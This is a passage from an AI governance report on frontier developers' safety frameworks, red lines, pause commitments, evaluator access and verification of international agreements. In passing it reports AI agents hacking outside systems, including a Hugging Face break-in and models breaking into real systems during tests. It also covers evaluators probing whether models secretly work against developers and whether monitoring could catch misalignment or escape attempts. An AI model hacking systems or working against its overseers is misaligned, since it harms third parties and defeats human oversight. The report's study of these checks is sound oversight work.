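OpenAI's hacking threshold comes closer to that case. Its 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model is rated Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards, the same promise it makes in its limits on AI-accelerated research.

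OpenAI has since given the Critical rating to two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that both had taken over its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute said the result supported the rating.

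The rating does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Under the promise, OpenAI may resume development as soon as it has specified the safeguards, and it judges for itself whether they are good enough. Customers also get the models with safeguards on, so the institute's test shows more about what a thief could do with the models than about what a customer could. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in late June and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so any halt must have been short. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI first judged a model Critical, when it specified the safeguards, and what its developers did in between.

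### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the early versions set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not provide them. The company always reserved the right to revise the policy, including in response to less careful competitors. Many people outside the company still took the policy as a promise to pause, if necessary, even if no other company did.

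On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew that promise. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It commits to trying to follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

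Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that Anthropic saw little point in binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

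The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He now expected the company to release a model whenever it persuaded itself that the benefits exceeded the risks. But he also thought that withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later.

Anthropic's argument is strongest when its rivals' models are as dangerous as its own, because a pause by one company would then remove little of the danger. The argument is weaker when Anthropic is ahead, because its own model might then account for most of the danger, and a pause would remove that danger until somebody caught up. Anthropic could have kept its promise for when it is ahead and dropped it for when rivals' models are as dangerous. It also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless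 rivals don't, has not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise because of a prediction about its competitors.

### Changes that readers are unlikely to notice

Other companies have loosened their frameworks too. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, just under half of all the changes weakened the frameworks.

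Zhu then checked whether a company's own account of a revision was enough for a reader to learn what had changed. In the eight revisions that came with an account, 64 percent of changes failed a strict test, which required the account to identify the commitment and the direction of the change. The accounts did not mention 30 percent of changes even in general terms. Companies were less open about weakened commitments, 70 percent of which failed the strict test, than about strengthened ones, 52 percent of which failed. The other four revisions were all by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of any of them.

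| Company | What changed | What the company's account told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its threshold for AI-accelerated research lost the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace | It had "sharpened" its capability levels |
| OpenAI | A commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access became optional | Nothing about this change |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 commitments weakened, removed or moved, 4 strengthened and 26 added | A long explanation of why it was loosening unilateral promises, but no full list |

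Anthropic is the only one of the twelve companies that publishes comparisons marking every edit. It has done so for five revisions, but not for the large one in February.

The figures on weakening are more reliable than those on disclosure. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and no second person coded them independently. When other Claude models repeated part of the coding, agreement was good on whether a change was a weakening and lower on whether the company had clearly announced it.

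Quiet revisions matter because leaders are penalized for breaking a promise only if somebody notices. An auditor who works from the latest version will also treat every weakened commitment as the standard. California already requires a large developer to justify material changes to its framework within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog. Zhu suggests that both should also require a list of every changed commitment, showing whether each became stronger or weaker. This would take companies very little effort and would let journalists and staff object while the change was still news.

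### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic kept a number in its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, or the company expects them to, and AI automating the research is plausibly a major reason.

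Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress has the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine. At double the rate, a year's progress would have the same effect as multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9).

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but in the private version the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The evaluator METR, which saw both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold progress in a year instead of the 81-fold progress at a factor of 2, a difference too small to measure reliably.

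In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. The public wording was therefore defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

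METR published its own estimate on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

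The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge for themselves. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers accelerate. That is a real danger in a race, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

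Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its sale of shares. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In early November, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom.

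Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for firmer evidence, which is sensible because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. The statement is more credible because it appears in a prospectus, where a misleading claim can lead to legal liability. But making it may not have hurt the company much, since investors may see faster AI research as good news.

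Meeting the threshold has not led to a pause. The policy's plans for this stage include:

- ambitious research into protecting the company from the best-resourced attackers
- recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour in the records
- systematic checks on whether its models have dangerous aims
- internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do

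Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* had already reported that the company completed the last of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bounty programmes for biological weapons safeguards.

The May 2025 version of the policy was stricter. At a similar threshold, it required security strong enough to protect model weights from hostile states, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. Security of roughly that strength is now among the recommendations for the whole industry. The February revision therefore removed the possibility of a compulsory pause less than nine months before Anthropic reached the threshold that might have caused one. Anthropic says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. It released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the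 day before the announcement.

### The calls to slow down in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that all AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could cause catastrophic damage.

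Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He argues that they can learn this from today's models, so an extra year or two would be well spent. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own.

| Step | Who has to act | What had happened by early December |
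|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access much like an employee's | Each company by itself | Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced arrangements |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Ten companies had promised common testing in the Paris declaration, with no known limit on speed |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | The United States and other governments | No known agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down |

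Amodei's rivals supported him much less strongly than the headlines suggested. Altman called outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would use them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk publicly sided with Amodei, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the general approach but thought the details needed work, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). None of these statements committed any company to slow down on its own.

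Amodei was no more optimistic about an international speed limit. He thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected it to be harder for them to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on limiting how fast AI improves itself. If he is right, rival governments could most realistically start with red lines on use, although these would do little about the acceleration that worried him.

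### Whether the companies slowed down

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 about eight weeks after the essay, and GPT-6.2 Astra was also in use by November. These releases didn't break any promise, and no release schedule could have, because neither Amodei nor Altman had committed his company to a particular speed. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast.

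METR estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before when Amodei called for restraint, which supports his description of the problem. But METR did its research between August and October, too early to detect any slowdown that began in mid-September. It would have to repeat the research in 2027 to find out whether Anthropic's pace had changed.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better guide to its intentions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would carry out the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry did. He also read self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company told investors it would lose to rivals without it. In September, Amodei had written that companies must pursue this kind of AI "very carefully, if at all".

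The two statements are compatible if Amodei wants everyone to slow down but expects that they won't. A leader in an assurance game behaves this way when she doesn't trust her rivals. But a leader who had no intention of slowing down would say the same things, so we can't tell from the statements alone whether Amodei is sincere. Letting in evaluators who might report bad news is better evidence.

Anthropic's spending commitments make restraint harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, often under multi-year commitments. The company needs revenue from better models to pay for this. Its chief executive can still slow development, but each month of delay costs more than it would have before the contracts.

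OpenAI's record is mixed too. Altman said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Delaying gives up some money and publicity, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. On 29 September, while Altman was presenting new products designed to work more independently, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, people with the authority to act on the warnings had received them and decided not to act.

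### The White House Accord

That same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord takes up one page. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes what it asks of each company, which amounts to four layers of control:

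1. Internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment, and block them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team to manage those controls.
3. An outside auditor to verify that the controls work.
4. An independent board committee to oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

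The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect by asking for an outside auditor to check the company's controls. Wang and colleagues had identified the lack of such a check as the main flaw in those commitments. But the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the company also publishes them, voters and rivals will know little more than before.

None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a checkable promise should name a responsible person, a date and a number, and include a power to stop that someone has used or tested. The accord as signed seems to have had none of these, but the administration has since supplied dates. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum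 standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

With less than four weeks to go before the first deadline, Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because both already have arrangements with outside evaluators. They may still need to make new appointments, since evaluators who study models don't necessarily audit companies' controls. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will better show whether the accord changes behaviour, because their chief executives had not promised in September to give outside evaluators access. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an auditor hired on 31 December could spend a month checking a company's controls before anyone has settled the minimum standards those controls must meet.

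## Who inside and around an AI company can hold its head to a red line

The White House Accord leaves it to boards and outside auditors to hold chief executives to their promises. Employees, investors, insurers and customers can also put pressure on chief executives. To enforce a red line, a group has to learn that the company has crossed it, and then either tell the public or stop the company. Most of these groups can do only one or two of these three things.

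| Group | Can it learn of a crossing? | Can it say so publicly? | Can it stop the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Yes, if managers or evaluators tell them | Yes, though they rarely do | Yes, by overruling or dismissing the chief executive |
| Trusts and foundations that choose directors | Only if somebody reports to them | Yes | Mostly indirectly, by replacing directors |
| Employees | Yes, if they work close to the tests | Yes, at some legal and financial risk | Only if many of them refuse to work or leave together |
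| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within the access they have negotiated | Yes, after the company has made redactions | No |
| Investors | Mostly from what the company publishes | Yes | Rarely, especially where founders control the votes |
| Insurers | From what the company declares to them | Seldom, because their dealings are confidential | No, but they can refuse cover |
| Customers | Mostly from what the company publishes | Yes | No, but they can stop buying |

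### The bodies that choose the directors

A board can dismiss a chief executive, so it matters who chooses the board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Seven co-founders, including Amodei, control the outcome of almost all other votes. They do so through a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes, according to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October filing to go public. They would lose this control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them belonged to the company that holds the share.

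Shareholders therefore can't vote Amodei out for delaying a model, which should make it easier for him to honour a red line, but they also can't vote him out for ignoring one. That leaves the trustees, who can't order a halt themselves. They would have to learn that the company had crossed the line, then elect directors willing to overrule or dismiss him. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended. The trustees aren't known to have opposed management over safety, even when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026.

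OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, can remove them, and initially held about 26 percent of the shares. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general allows the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

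Formally, this committee is the strongest check at either company. But at the time of the reorganisation, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The main exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

### OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive

OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, but in 2023 it could not make a dismissal last. On 17 November, the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal.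 Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. But it had no successor the staff would accept, had not won over its largest investor, and never gave employees a full explanation. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

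Altman's dismissal was not a test of a red line. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors lacked accurate information as well as a plan. If a board had an outside evaluator's written finding and had already shown staff its plan for stopping, it would have a much better chance of keeping its employees' support.

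### Employees

The staff who brought Altman back could presumably also stop him, if enough of them refused to work. Google's employees put similar pressure on their company in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that red line in February 2025, less than seven years later.

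In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a more cautious request. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, because no company or country would want to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also made no demands of their own employers, named no threshold, and did not say they would stop work if a company crossed one.

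The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. A statement signed by the bosses puts little pressure on them, but it lets people at each company know that their counterparts elsewhere share their worry, which is useful in an assurance game. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

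Employees can also raise concerns privately, but executives may ignore them. OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored internal safety warnings before the July break-in. The company's safety committee might have been more receptive, but its clearest power is over releases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned frontier developers from punishing certain employees who go to the authorities. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and normally have to share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

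SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 covers reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, go further by protecting people who go public if the authorities fail to act on a report or if the public is in imminent danger.

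It is too early to judge these protections by their use, as California's attorney general doesn't have to publish annual anonymised figures on the reports until 2027. An older case suggests that press coverage can achieve a lot without a new law. OpenAI used to tell departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Vox reported this in May 2024, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former staff from those agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Few employees would risk that much to report something they weren't certain about.

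### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can look for problems without risking their own jobs at the company. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about how well a company monitors the models its staff use.

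Anthropic and OpenAI have set up quite different arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators at Anthropic, such as Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and have weaker rights to publish.

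OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later, with a separate subject for each of four organisations:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In such a run, a model learns by trial and error.
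- Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risk | Selected models, records and tests on an agreed subject |
| People and time | Six people, with access meant to be ongoing | Six people for four months (Apollo Research); six weeks (Transluce) |
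| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its first high-access assessment a week after finishing the work | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Independent reports, but with limits on what some assessors can include |

OpenAI's power to delay publication of assessors' findings could keep attackers from learning a way around a model's safeguards before the company fixes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. But a delay could also last until after the release that a finding should have prevented.

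The limits on publication matter more. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell an Apollo Research evaluator that a model crossed a threshold last week. If she isn't on a list of pre-approved staff, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can then publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but probably not that a model had crossed a red line.

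Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is a serious gap for a red line on automated AI research, because half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models that can automate AI research to themselves.

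But Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and its evaluators can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This could be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because it connects people who can discover that a red line has been crossed with people who can stop a release. Employees' warnings would be harder to dismiss if employees could also take them directly to the committee.

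Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that it isn't getting that access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

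### What evaluators have found so far

Preparing for an outside check has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had overlooked. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

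METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is a useful baseline because the reviewers did not have embedded access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. The older terms of the review let Anthropic veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or training.

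Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. In an earlier review, METR had found that Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Reading a company's documents can therefore be enough to expose a weak argument, but reviewers who have only the documents can't find what the company has failed to write down.

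METR had much better access for its November work on how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's findings may have influenced Anthropic's decision five days later to declare its threshold met, though the company cited its own forecasts.

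In this case, better access led to less public evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but in November it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so legislators at least know what to ask for.

### Whether evaluators are independent enough

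Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a company could be barred from auditing it. METR also acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an exercise with four companies, that its need for good relations with developers affected how it worked.

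These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave. Even they don't always succeed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that its ties haven't kept it quiet, but it can do nothing further if the company disagrees.

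Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas auditors normally check companies against settled standards. Evaluators therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which outside scientists can't help improve without seeing the evidence, so she would prefer companies to publish more of it. An evaluator's private verdict on a red line can alert a board but may not convince a rival government.

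### Investors, insurers and customers

Investors could punish a company that takes reckless risks, but there is no well-documented case of a falling share price leading a frontier company to hold back a model. OpenAI's biggest investor helped bring Altman back in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning, as Basu notes, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On 10 November, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Nine days later it went public in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever.

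Securities law helps with disclosure, since executives can face lawsuits for hiding a known danger from shareholders. But once a company has described the danger in its prospectus, it is largely protected from those suits, and the law doesn't require it to do anything about the danger.

Altman said OpenAI was delaying its own public offering because the company should first be able to "make confident safety decisions". This implies that public shareholders would make such decisions harder, which is probably true at a company where they can vote. The delay is the clearest case of investor pressure affecting a safety-related choice, but the choice was to avoid that pressure. Altman may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

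Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents, because they pay for them. An insurer could charge companies with strong safeguards less, or refuse to pay claims if a company released a model past a capability threshold without them. But insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than it might need for multibillion-dollar claims.

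Such a low limit also weakens the incentive. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An insurer that would pay at most $300 million expects to lose only $300,000 a year, so even an accurate premium would reflect just 0.03 percent of the expected loss. Legislators could strengthen the incentive by requiring developers to carry much more cover, as American law does for nuclear plants. No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier company delay a release.

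Large customers can push an AI company's head to keep a red line or to abandon it. The Pentagon pushed against one when Anthropic asked for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued the government instead of giving up its limits. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although another court had found a parallel one unconstitutional. Anthropic's refusal may be the best example so far of an AI company's head holding to a limit despite serious consequences, in this case against a customer's wishes.

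### When everyone gains from growth

All these checks are weaker because most of the people involved gain when the company grows. Employees and investors own shares. The OpenAI Foundation's charitable work depends largely on the value of its stake. In some of these pilots, the companies don't pay the evaluators who assess them, but the evaluators still need the companies to give them access.

Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, made a version of this case against Anthropic in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his list of the company's choices, which included computing deals worth $500 billion, the abandoned promise to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying Mythos and refusing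 to sell to companies based in China. He also argued that a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it is at the frontier.

Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were expensive but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list does show that a growing company will sometimes give up revenue for safety. Cotra adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents. But in each case, the company decided for itself how much to give up. Amodei's argument about the frontier is also hard to reconcile with a long halt, because a company that stops for long enough will fall behind it.

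Another reply is that big investors, such as pension funds, own shares across the whole economy and would lose far more from a catastrophe than they could gain from one AI company. That gives them more reason to support limits on every developer at once than to want a single company to stop while its rivals, whose shares they also own, carry on.

A financial interest is also less of an obstacle to finding out about a crossing than to stopping one. The employees who warned OpenAI's executives could speak up even if they owned shares, but a director who votes to shelve a finished model accepts a large and certain loss on behalf of everyone around her. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to do this than most, because they are not allowed to hold its stock directly. They would be even better placed if METR's unredacted findings went straight to them, as Transluce's will go to OpenAI's committee.

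## How monitoring could show leaders that a red line has been crossed

Governments that agree on a red line will want evidence about each other's projects that they can check for themselves, because the word of evaluators the companies chose will not be enough. They will want that evidence before a cheater can build a lasting lead.

Outsiders can look for evidence that a red line has been crossed in the chips and data centres that companies use to build frontier AI, in the calculations those chips perform, in the finished models, and in what employees know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to find the chips, check that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and make sure that testers have examined the right model. Only the last of these requires access to the model itself, so how much a suspicious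 government would need to see depends on the type of red line.

| Red line | What inspectors must find out | Can hardware reveal a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on how many AI chips a country owns | Where the chips are | Yes |
| A limit on the size of a training run | Where the chips are and what they are calculating | Yes, within a margin of error |
| No AI that improves itself without human approval | Who or what is directing the research | Only that a large training run took place |
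| No model that helps people build biological weapons | What the model can explain to a novice | No |
| No model that can mislead its developers about its abilities | Whether its test results are genuine | No |

Hardware limits are easier to check, but they restrict computing power, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and monitors would then have to detect smaller training runs, which are easier to hide.

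### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification. Each could eventually provide separate evidence of a violation, even one that a government is determined to hide. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

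The party under inspection would declare its chips and what it does with them. Inspectors would then check that it did the work it declared, that the rules allowed this work, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there were no undeclared chips. A party that wants to cheat needs to evade only the weakest of these checks, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if a country can hide another one.

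| Layer | What it can detect | How a cheat might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data a chip used, from records the chip signs | Exploit a flaw in the chip, or tamper with its design or manufacture | Basic versions exist but are probably too easy to hack |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Encrypt or disguise the traffic, or use connections without taps | Needs research, and the strongest version needs new hardware |
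| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-runs of declared work | More computation than the declared work requires | Stay within the margin of error, or fake results that seem to pass a re-run | Needs research, though small trials have begun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee knows and is willing to report | Involve only a few loyal people and watch them closely | Could start soon |
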